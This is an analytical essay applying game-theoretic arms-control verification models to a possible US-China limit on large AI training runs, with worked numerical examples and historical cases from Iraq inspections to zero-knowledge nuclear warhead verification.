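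*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states rarely grant the access needed to verify arms limits because the verifier cannot credibly promise not to exploit what it learns. The access that shows compliance may also reveal facts that weaken the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off. They reject the common explanation that states refuse limits because a rival might cheat in secret, since a state that wants to prove its compliance can give the other side enough access to catch any violation.

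### The model

A prover could arm itself, and a verifier wants to prevent this. In every round they divide something worth 1, such as influence over a region. Each values the next round at δ times the current one, so all the rounds together are worth 1/(1 − δ). A round has four steps:

1. The verifier offers a division or resorts to conflict, which ends the game. Conflict stands for any costly response, including war, sanctions and an arms race.
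2. The prover decides whether to open itself to monitoring, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If the prover accepts, it may try to arm at a cost of k. The attempt succeeds with probability λ, and everyone learns of a success at once. After a failure the prover has to pay again for another attempt.
4. At the start of the next round, the verifier may detect an attempt that failed. The detection probability is τc if the prover is closed, so that the verifier has only its own spies and satellites, and τo if it is open. There are no false alarms.

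In AI, an attempt would be a period of work on a forbidden training run, a newly armed prover would be a state that has the finished model, and conflict would be an all-out race, perhaps with sabotage.

The letter W stands for what a state expects from conflict. The figures in the last column are invented for the example below.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Value of the next round relative to this one | 0.9 |
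| k | Cost of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.1 or 0.2 |
| W(V, closed) | Verifier's conflict value if the prover is closed | 6.5 |
| W(V, open) | The same if the prover is open | 6.5 or more |
| W(P, closed) | Prover's conflict value if it is closed | 2 |
| W(P, open) | The same if it is open | 2 or less |
| W(P, armed) | Prover's conflict value once newly armed | 8 |

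Without a deal, the prover tries to arm whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost, and the verifier either tolerates this or turns to conflict. The prover also stays closed because openness would weaken it in a conflict, as Coe and Vaynman explain in their online appendix. It does not stay closed to hide its arming, which the verifier already expects. Secrecy is therefore poor evidence of cheating, although American officials treated Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors as such evidence before the 2003 war. By the same reasoning, Trump's refusal to "open it up" and China's secrecy do not show that the United States or China would break a limit.

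### When a verifier's own intelligence is enough

The two states may be able to make a closed deal, an agreement that each side checks only with its own intelligence. One state, the prover, promises not to arm, and the other, the verifier, offers it a better division in return. If the verifier catches the prover cheating, both act as they would have without a deal.

Let N(V) and N(P) be what the verifier and the prover expect without a deal. The surplus S is what a deal saves by avoiding conflict and the cost of arming:

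S = 1/(1 − δ) − N(V) − N(P)

Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 states that a closed deal is possible if and only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ[W(P, armed) − N(P)] − k

The right-hand side is what the prover expects to gain by cheating, which equals the chance of success times the gain from success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is the most the prover can lose by cheating. The verifier can offer the prover the whole surplus as a reward for complying. The prover loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, because everyone would see that, or if the attempt fails and the verifier detects it.

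In the example all the rounds together are worth 10. Conflict leaves the verifier with 6.5 and the prover with 2, and wastes 1.5. With these numbers the verifier would choose conflict rather than let the prover keep trying to arm, so N(V) is 6.5, N(P) is 2 and S is 1.5. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success,

0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8τc) × 1.5 ≥ 0.9 × 0.2 × (8 − 2) − 0.1

0.27 + 1.08τc ≥ 0.98

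τc ≥ 0.66

If λ is 0.1, the verifier needs to detect only about 25 per cent of failed attempts. These probabilities apply to a single round, so a prover that keeps cheating has to escape detection each time. Even so, if λ is 0.2 and the verifier detects 66 per cent of failed attempts, a prover that keeps trying until it succeeds or is caught would succeed about 28 per cent of the time. The prover still has reason to keep the deal because cheating does not benefit it on average.

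Under Corollary 1, a closed deal will occur if and only if the verifier's own monitoring is good enough relative to the prover's temptation to cheat. The deal does not depend on trust, because the verifier knows that the prover would arm if it would benefit from doing so.

### Why access creates a new problem

If the verifier's own intelligence falls short, the prover can agree to an open deal, which also relies on access that it grants. Proposition 3 sets two conditions for this. The transparency requirement is the inequality for a closed deal with τo in place of τc. If access has made conflict more attractive to the verifier than its no-deal outcome, the conflict values for an open prover also replace N(V) and N(P). The security requirement is new:

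1 + δW(V, open) − k + δ[λW(P, armed) + (1 − λ)N(P)] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The condition is easier to read if everything is counted from the next round:

W(V, open) + [λW(P, armed) + (1 − λ)N(P) − k/δ] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The first term is what the verifier could get by turning against a prover that has let inspectors in. The bracketed expression is what the prover could get by shutting the inspectors out and trying to arm. A deal has to give each state at least as much as it could get by leaving, so it can work only if these two amounts add up to no more than the total to be divided.

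A deal is always possible if access reveals only whether the prover is arming (Corollary 2). This holds however much the prover would gain from new weapons, and monitoring never has to be perfect. If the verifier could see every attempt to arm as it began, it would be no worse off militarily than without a deal, and both states would save the costs of arming and of the response. The prover would have no reason to refuse access. Hidden arming alone therefore cannot explain why deals fail. They fail when access also gives the verifier information that it can use against the prover and cannot commit not to use.

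The corollary depends on Coe and Vaynman's assumption that rounds are short enough that an attempt is unlikely to succeed before the verifier can react. If λ is above about 0.27 in the example, even a monitor that catches every failed attempt is not enough, because too many attempts succeed before the first report arrives.

Now suppose that access does reveal other secrets. Corollary 3 states that, where a closed deal is impossible, an open deal will occur if and only if some level of monitoring meets both requirements. With λ at 0.2, a prover that shuts out the inspectors and tries to arm can expect

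0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 2 − 0.1/0.9 = 3.09

The verifier already expects 6.5 from conflict, and adding 3.09 leaves only 0.41 of the total of 10. If access raises what the verifier expects from conflict by more than 0.41, the deal fails.

Compare an ordinary inspection with a tool that reveals less. Both move some conflict value from the prover to the verifier:

| | Inspection | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Detection probability | 70% | 75% |
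| Value shifted to the verifier | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Detection needed after the shift | 79% | 69% |
| Most the verifier will leave the prover | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| What the prover can get by closing and arming | 3.09 | 3.09 |
| Deal possible? | No | Yes |

After the inspection, the verifier can expect 7.3 from conflict, so it will leave the prover no more than 2.7. The prover can foresee this and could do better by closing its sites and arming, so it never lets the inspectors in. Even an inspection that caught every attempt would fail if it shifted 0.8.

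The inspection also detects too little. Its detection probability of 70 per cent would have met the original requirement of 66 per cent, but the shift raises the requirement to 79 per cent. This is because a stronger verifier leaves the prover a smaller reward for complying, while the prize for arming is still 8. The tool passes both tests. Its advantage over the inspection comes almost entirely from revealing less, since its detection probability is only five points higher.

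### How fast cheating would pay in AI

Nobody can measure these values for the United States and China, but the example shows which matter most. Each row below changes one feature of the case, with λ at 0.2.

| Case | Detection needed if access reveals nothing else | Largest shift the deal can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 66% | 0.41 |
| Cheating succeeds half as fast (λ = 0.1) | 25% | 1.01 |
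| The prize is smaller (6 instead of 8) | 32% | 0.81 |
| The prize is larger (9.5 instead of 8) | 91% | 0.11 |
| Conflict costs each state a further 0.5 | 34% | 1.31 |

Anything that makes cheating more attractive makes a deal harder to reach, because the verifier needs to see more and the prover can't safely reveal as much. If cheating took twice as long, even the inspection that shifts 0.8 would be acceptable.

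Whether a verifier can catch a training run in time depends on how long the run takes compared with how long the verifier needs to notice it and respond. The example run described earlier would take about 52 days on 50,000 H100 chips. Once it ends, the state can copy the weights and hide them, so a report after two months would come too late. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that a regime that finds a forbidden run only after the model exists supplies information but no warning. Slowing the run helps as much as speeding up the report. If the state had only 5,000 of these chips outside monitoring, the run would take about 520 days, and the verifier could rely on much weaker evidence in any one month.

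AI systems that do AI research could shorten that time and make the prize larger. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research but are less sure how much it would accelerate capabilities. That uncertainty makes negotiation harder. Modest monitoring could deter a secret run that brought only a somewhat better model, but if the run brought a lasting monopoly, the state would be in the position of the fourth row, or a worse one.

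How much a state gains by cheating also depends on the limit chosen. Coe and Vaynman note that an agreement allowing a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. Similarly, a state that secretly exceeded a high compute threshold by a fifth would gain little over a rival that trained right up to it, but it would gain far more from its first hidden run if all large runs were banned.

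The last row suggests that a well-founded fear of losing control of AI could make inspections acceptable even if the inspections themselves did not improve. If both governments thought that an AI race would cause accidents that harmed them both, a deal would prevent more harm, so it could last even if inspections revealed more about each side.

Coe and Vaynman's model is probably too optimistic for AI because it assumes that everyone learns at once when the prover has armed. They expect the prover to reveal its new power in order to bargain. A state with a secret AI system might instead stay quiet, keep collecting the rewards of the deal, and use the system to build its successor. The gain from cheating would then be larger than in the example, and the verifier would need to detect more of the cheating.

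### Which secrets sit beside the evidence

How much an inspection weakens the inspected state depends on what else the inspectors can see. Coe and Vaynman describe secrets as "colocated" with the activity being limited. They contrast a ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of nuclear weapons, with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is small in scale, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors might need access to many military bases, where they would see much more than at the plants.

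A compute threshold resembles the ban on production because large runs need large clusters, which inspectors can count. A ban on automated AI research is closer to the ban on weapons work, because inspectors would have to read the internal records that contain laboratories' methods.

But even checking a compute threshold could expose secrets. According to Daley, a monitor might ask about chip inventories, the links between chips, network traffic and the training workload. From these it could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process. It could also learn which sites do national-security work, because the same cluster may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency at different times.

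The United States and China would probably fear different losses. American companies have the stronger models, so American officials would worry most about revealing training methods that could help Chinese laboratories catch up. Chinese officials would have reason to worry about their chip supply, because an inspector who counted the chips in a Chinese data centre might find out which restricted chips had got through American export controls, and the United States could then close the route. Each side could also learn where to aim sabotage. The two states would therefore have unequal losses even if they gave each other the same access, though Coe and Vaynman's main results still hold when both states can arm and be monitored.

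Coe and Vaynman also expect inspections to do less harm to a state where a free press already reports on the country and civilian companies own the sites than to one where the government conceals much of its affairs and the armed forces run the sites. American AI development fits the first description better than Chinese development, but American clusters also do military work, and the companies have commercial secrets.

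AI secrets also fit the model imperfectly. In the model, information does damage only if conflict breaks out, but a better training method would help a rival's companies even while both governments respected the agreement. The prover in the model also recovers its old position in a conflict as soon as it closes its sites again. That is plausible for the location of mobile missiles, which can move, but much less plausible for a training method, which inspectors would remember. A state deciding whether to open its runs would have to treat such a loss as permanent. Some AI secrets may leak without any inspections, in which case opening up would do less damage.

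### Where AI falls among dual-use technologies

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, but states have managed to limit some technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether the two uses require different development and production, how the technology is deployed, and how fast a state can convert one use to the other. A verifier needs to see more when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

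Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many applications tend to spread furthest. The more integrated a technology is, the more an inspector can learn about things the agreement does not cover, so granting access is riskier for the inspected state. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, low distinguishability reduces the probability of detecting a violation with a given amount of access, and high integration means that access shifts more power towards the verifier.

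Vaynman and Volpe applied the two variables to 24 military technologies. Because some technologies changed category over time, this gave them 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles after 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships, aircraft, artillery: agreements that relied on national intelligence or restricted inspections |
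| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, spacecraft after 1970: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom-right category the "dead zone". It contains five cases, and the only agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has major verification problems. The pattern supports their theory, but five cases is a small sample, and they acknowledge that politics and the balance of power also matter.

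Their conclusion places AI in the dead zone because any clue to a system's purpose would lie deep in its code, and AI will probably become part of a great many weapons and products. They expect the challenges to be insurmountable. Models are indeed hard to tell apart. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could distinguish banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones by their neutron emissions. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's weights offer no comparable signal of how it will behave.

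But this forecast concerns limits on military AI systems. A compute threshold would apply to every large run, commercial or military, so the verifier would not have to know the run's purpose. The verifier would still have to distinguish a large run from a small one, or from a cluster serving customers. That is difficult, but these differences leave more physical traces than a run's purpose does. Coe and Vaynman mention that between the world wars, the great powers similarly could not separate military vehicles from civilian ones but could in principle have banned all motor vehicles. The burden on civilians made that unattractive, and a cap on all large AI runs would also place a heavy burden on civilians.

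A compute threshold would move AI some way towards the top-right category, where states have reached agreements by relying on their own intelligence or by restricting inspections. It would not reduce integration, since the same chips would still serve the whole economy. Daley similarly places large AI clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and recognise, and biotechnology, where the same vessel can make beer or a biological weapon. Restrictions on models or research methods would stay in the dead zone.

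Vaynman and Volpe suggest that for technologies such as AI, states might do better to limit behaviour than capabilities. The commitment that Bessent described in November, to involve humans in major military operations, limits behaviour. But other states can respond to a violation of such a limit only after it has done harm. That may be tolerable for a single drone strike, but a limit on behaviour offers little protection against a model that is dangerous as soon as it exists.

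### Whether better analysis makes agreement harder

Better sensors and software could detect more with less access, but Daley argued in August 2026 that for AI such gains reduce security, and that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement." Vaynman had already asked whether they do so in conventional and nuclear arms control, according to the Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*.

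Daley's test case is a US-Chinese agreement under which each side would declare every training run above a set size in advance and let the other monitor it. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. The agreement would give warning without capping development. Daley thinks even this is plausible only if neither state expects a small lead to turn into a lasting monopoly.

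Records of training runs would reveal more to a rival than they appear to. A series of reports on chip use might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and outages might show how reliable a country's computing is. An analyst could combine the records with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model will arrive. The rival could also store the data and analyse it again years later with better AI.

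Daley concludes that this creates a loop. The prover fears such inferences and releases less data, so the verifier becomes less sure of compliance and asks for more access. Domestic opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and gives the prover more to fear. AI speeds up this loop because it improves both analysis and evasion.

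The first part of Daley's argument follows from Coe and Vaynman's model, provided it is read as a claim about what can happen, not what will. Suppose better software raises the tool's detection probability from 75 to 95 per cent. The deal survives if the software also raises the shift from 0.2 to 0.35, but fails if the shift reaches 0.5, despite the better detection. Once detection is high enough, improving it further does not help the deal and may harm it. Below that level, improvement may make a deal possible. Daley does not measure how fast unwanted inference grows compared with detection, so his argument shows that better software could undermine a deal, but not that it tends to.

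He also gives too little weight to analysis that needs no access. Better software can find a hidden cluster in satellite images that the verifier would have collected anyway. In the example, raising the chance of detection from 50 to 75 per cent would make a closed deal possible. The same analysis might reveal other secrets, but the prover could not prevent that by refusing inspections. If it moved 0.4 to the verifier with or without an agreement, the chance of detection needed for a closed deal would rise to only 72 per cent. An open deal would still be possible after a further shift of up to 0.33, compared with 0.41 before. The prover should count against inspections only what they add to its rival's knowledge, including what the rival can learn by combining inspection data with other sources.

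The loop is harder to derive from the model, where the demand for proof has a natural limit. Once the verifier can detect enough to make cheating unprofitable, the remaining doubt does not justify asking for more. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, argues that politics keeps raising the standard, because experts can estimate how likely a method is to miss a violation but politicians decide how much risk to accept. During the test-ban talks, opponents of a treaty used a real method of muffling underground explosions to argue that no verification would be good enough. Opponents of a compute threshold could easily do the same, since someone can always propose a cleverer way to divide a run among small clusters. The loop is therefore a reasonable prediction about domestic politics, but better analysis alone would not produce it.

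Pessimism on both sides could have the same effect without any bad faith. The tool that detects 75 per cent and shifts 0.2 is good enough for a deal, but both sides will reject it if the verifier cautiously assumes it detects only 65 per cent and the prover fears a shift of 0.5. Daley expects provers to assume the worst when they assess the risk of granting access. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, counts avoiding worst-case thinking among the main lessons of nuclear verification. That advice is sound for a verifier, which can often survive a missed violation if it has time to respond, but it is harder for a prover to follow if the secret at stake is a training method, which it cannot take back once disclosed.

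Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means that monitoring equipment and procedures should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the prover should be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. He also wants joint tests of what each method detects and what it leaks, before governments commit to positions. In the example, this would mean finding methods like the tool and giving both sides reason to believe the figures for it. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown this to work for a whole monitoring system against a hostile state. Until someone does, a prover has little basis for expecting a loss of 0.2 rather than 0.8.

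## How earlier arms control dealt with proof and secrecy

States have had to choose between proof and secrecy in many arms negotiations, and the results give a rough test of Coe and Vaynman's theory. If it is right, states should have agreed only to limits they could check from outside or through inspections that revealed little else. The test is rough because Coe and Vaynman chose most of these cases themselves and judged in hindsight how dangerous an inspection had looked to the government that accepted or refused it.

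### Iraq, 1991–2003

After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and to let inspectors confirm that it had done so. Iraq had little credibility because it had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war and concealed most of its biological weapons work until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

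Iraq still obstructed inspectors, almost always at presidential palaces or sites belonging to the Special Security Office, according to Coe and Vaynman, who draw on research by Gregory Koblentz. The palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed to question its staff, but it also protected Saddam. He had good reason to worry about his safety, because the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

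Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. In 2002 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing such weapons. They had almost no direct evidence, but they attributed this to Iraq's skill at concealment. An American-led coalition invaded in March 2003, and the team that later searched the country found no stockpiles.

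Coe and Vaynman believe that if inspections had posed no threat to the regime, Iraq would have accepted them in full and the war would not have happened. That is probably too confident. Removing Saddam had been official policy under American law since 1998, so even a clean inspection report might not have satisfied the American government. Saddam may also have wanted some doubt to remain. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a 2015 review from Sandia National Laboratories, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues recall him saying that he wanted his neighbours to think he had nuclear weapons but expected the CIA to work out that he didn't. Coe and Vaynman consider this kind of explanation mistaken. On either account, Iraq had reasons to refuse access even though it had no banned weapons.

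### Limits chosen because states could check them

In the test-ban talks of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union needed a way to show that a tremor was not a secret nuclear test. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, made knowing that inspectors could also spy, and Daley points out that neither came from a seismologist.

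To illustrate what the difference could have meant, suppose there were 50 doubtful tremors a year, inspectors chose at random which to visit, and a visit always exposed a bomb test if there had been one.

| Secret tests in a year | Chance of finding at least one with three visits | With seven visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 28% | 55% |

Neither offer would have helped much against a single test. Seven visits would have seriously hindered a state that needed a series of tests to develop a new weapon, while three would have hindered it much less. Real inspectors would have done better than this because they would have investigated the most suspicious tremors first.

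The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, and they never agreed on a complete ban. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, and left underground tests legal. Both countries carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, and nearly all of the later tests were underground.

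The great powers had made a similar choice between the world wars. They limited large warships, which took years to build in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections "clearly unnecessary" for counting them. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors, and Britain refused to admit any because they would have discovered how few supplies it had, a shortage the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". According to Coe and Vaynman, the government worried about its friends as well as its enemies, since France might have stopped believing British promises to defend it. States keep secrets to hide weakness as well as strength, and a government whose best models were worse than its rivals supposed might refuse inspection for the same reason.

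In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to freeze their numbers of missile silos and submarine launch tubes. Similar talks had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which by 1972 let each side count the other's silos without permission. Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. But the agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, which satellites could not detect, and during the 1970s both sides fitted more warheads to each missile.

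The test ban and SALT I both lasted, but they left the rivals free to compete in ways that were harder to observe. A limit on training compute would probably have the same effect, pushing developers towards distillation and more efficient methods.

### When states let inspectors in

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side had to show that it had destroyed its missiles and was not making new ones. Satellites alone could not confirm this, because crews could move the missiles on trucks at night.

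In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile-related site at any time. The Soviet Union refused, fearing that inspectors would learn about missiles the treaty did not cover. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology, radar and manufacturing methods. In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, the United States proposed continuous access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit that would identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of a permitted one. Negotiators knew that some violations could escape this system but thought it would detect enough of them.

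The Soviet leadership had also changed its mind about inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it concluded that its generals were resisting them more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. Egel and Vaynman (2021) add in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that earlier Soviet leaders had feared openness to Western audiences would also weaken the system's authority at home. Governments can therefore come to see inspections as less dangerous without any new technology.

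The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

South Africa opened up with much less bargaining. It had secretly built six nuclear bombs. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1990, had the bombs dismantled and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but he did not reveal the bombs to the public until March 1993. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then had to establish that no bomb was left and that South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium, the explosive material in the bombs. South Africa gave the agency's inspectors access to former weapons sites, staff and the operating records of its enrichment plant. The inspectors calculated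 how much uranium the plant could have produced and compared this with the declared stock. At first the figures did not quite match, but after further work they found no sign that anything was missing.

South Africa and Iraq had both stopped their weapons programmes, but South Africa had much less to fear from inspections. It had already destroyed its bomb designs, no foreign power was using inspectors to plot against its government, and it wanted to end its isolation. South Africa's experience is encouraging for states that have given up an activity altogether, but the United States and China would be in a more difficult position under any limit that let them continue AI development, because their training methods would still be valuable to a rival.

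### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Past nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly counted missiles, bombers and submarines rather than warheads. If a future treaty covered warheads in storage or required their destruction, inspectors would need to confirm that the object in a container was a real warhead, but its owner would not want them to learn how it worked. This verification problem is the closest technical precedent for checking a training run without copying its methods.

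The older solution is an information barrier. An instrument measures radiation from the inspected object, a computer analyses the measurements, and the inspectors see only a green or red light. The computer may check for agreed attributes, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, or compare the object with a template, which is a measurement of a warhead that inspectors already accept as genuine. Russia, the United States and the IAEA worked on the attribute approach from 1996 to 2002, but its weakness is that the owner knows exactly which fakes would pass.

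Both approaches also require each side to trust the box. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, explains that the host, the state that owns the warhead, has to be sure the box does not leak secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure the host has not rigged it to show green every time. The more complicated the box, the harder it is to satisfy both.

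A method proposed in 2012 avoids recording the secret at all. It borrows from zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic procedures that convince someone a claim is true without revealing anything else. The proposal illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags contain the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts an equal, large and random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that she has been honest. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair. If the totals match, Bob can be confident that the bags held the same number, but he can't work out what it was.

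The three researchers published a version for warheads in 2014 as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*. It compares a test object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine:

1. The two sides agree on a total count that every detector should show at the end.
2. Out of the inspector's sight, the host prepares two sets of detectors. It gives each detector a preload, a starting count equal to the agreed total minus what the detector would record behind a genuine warhead.
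3. The inspector chooses at random which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the test object.
4. Both sides watch while a neutron source irradiates the objects and the detectors behind them.
5. If the objects match, every detector shows the agreed total, apart from random variation.

Suppose the agreed total is 1,200, and a detector behind a genuine warhead would record 700 neutrons. The host preloads 500, so the final count is about 1,200. The inspector would get the same count with no preload and nothing in the beam, so she learns nothing about the design. If a fake lets 850 neutrons through, the detector shows about 1,350. The random variation is about 37 counts, so an excess of 150 is very unlikely to be chance, though an excess of 30 would be easy to miss.

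The random choice prevents the host from relying on a special preload to match a fake. A host that tried this with one genuine warhead and one fake would have a 50 per cent chance of getting the pairing it needed in each round, but only a 1 in 32 chance, or about 3 per cent, of getting it five times in a row. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 95 per cent after five rounds.

### What the experiments have shown

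The 2014 results were calculations. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues ran the first physical test in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warhead parts. They hid the cubes under an aluminium hood and placed seven detectors behind them. The detectors contained droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so the host had no electronics to rig.

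With a matching object, the counts varied randomly around the agreed total of 1,191, as the theory predicts. The team then tried four fakes. It easily detected a pattern reversed from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, gave a weaker signal that would occur by chance about 1.3 per cent of the time. The team concluded that a change of that size might need a stricter criterion or more measurements.

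Philippe and colleagues also calculated how often a cheating host would escape if it presented nine fakes along with one genuine reference warhead. Suppose the host prepares nine preloads to suit the fakes and one to suit the reference. The inspector gives the reference its own preload with a probability of 1 in 10, and everything then matches. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test misses 10 per cent of the time in their example. The host therefore escapes with a probability of

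0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

A second independent round would cut this to about 4 per cent. The experiment used only one neutron energy, one viewing angle and no nuclear material.

The fast neutrons in this method interact similarly with different isotopes (forms of the same element with different atomic masses), so a host might replace weapons-grade plutonium with a lower grade without the inspectors noticing. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have developed methods that distinguish isotopes better. In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues proposed one that uses metal foils of secret thickness to disguise the measurements.

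*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) describes a test that uses slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs at characteristic energies. The host puts a filter in the beam without revealing its composition and leaves it there while both sides measure the reference and the test object. The inspectors can compare the two results but can't separate the object's contribution from the filter's. In the experiment, the researchers used molybdenum and tungsten in a 90:10 ratio in place of two plutonium isotopes. The test detected 50:50 and 10:90 mixtures in about five minutes per object. It also detected a box made to look like the genuine cylinder from the front, once the researchers turned it.

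These fakes were fairly crude. Reactor-grade plutonium contains about 60 per cent of the main isotope, so a realistic substitution would be somewhat harder to detect than the 50:50 mixture. Technicians must also take the warhead apart first, because its explosives would block most of the slow neutrons. An earlier simulation in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* suggested that measurements could take less than a second.

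In the final report on Sandia's COGNIZANT project, Marleau (2025) objects that in both the Princeton and MIT methods the host still puts secret information into the equipment, so the inspectors cannot examine everything. Sandia has tried to remove this source of suspicion with instruments that have a single detector inside a rotating mask, with the two objects being compared on opposite sides. Wherever one half of the mask blocks radiation, the opposite half lets it through, so if the objects are identical, the total count stays the same as the mask turns.

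In August 2025 Marleau's team tested two instruments of this type at Pantex, the American plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. The team measured two nuclear assemblies with their explosives and electrical parts removed, and reports that both instruments could confirm a match and detect a difference. This test was much closer to a real inspection than measuring metal cubes. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) reports that twenty laboratory trials produced alarms for mismatched objects about as often as the team's model predicted. But the inspection procedure still hides the counts and shows inspectors only whether a count has crossed a threshold. Marleau warns that small fluctuations could reveal design information if someone saved the data from many measurements.

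Other problems remain whichever detector the inspectors use. In their 2015 review, Marleau and colleagues point out that the method proves only that objects are alike. If the reference is an empty container, a row of empty containers will pass. Inspectors could choose a warhead from a deployed missile without warning, but they would then have to guard or watch it until every later test was over. A failed test can also reveal secrets, because the counts no longer cancel out. In the extreme case, if the neutron source never came on, the inspectors would see the preload, which is a negative image of the warhead. Even a slight misalignment could reveal edges over many tests. A warhead measurement may take hours, so inspectors cannot repeat it thousands of times as easily as cryptographers can repeat their tests.

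In 2023, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* noted that nobody had fully worked out an optimal procedure. No treaty has yet used a zero-knowledge method to authenticate a warhead.

### The end of New START and the case against arms control

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their exact shape, which protected the design without electronics. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The inspection method had worked for years, but it could not preserve the treaty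 once relations had collapsed.

Some critics expect any arms control agreement between real adversaries to fail. Trachtenberg (2025), a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that Russia and China want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve, so no treaty can serve both sides. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when countries need it least. He also points to a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating, and to the Soviet build-up of large missiles after the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. He favours talking to rivals but warns against turning the talks into negotiations.

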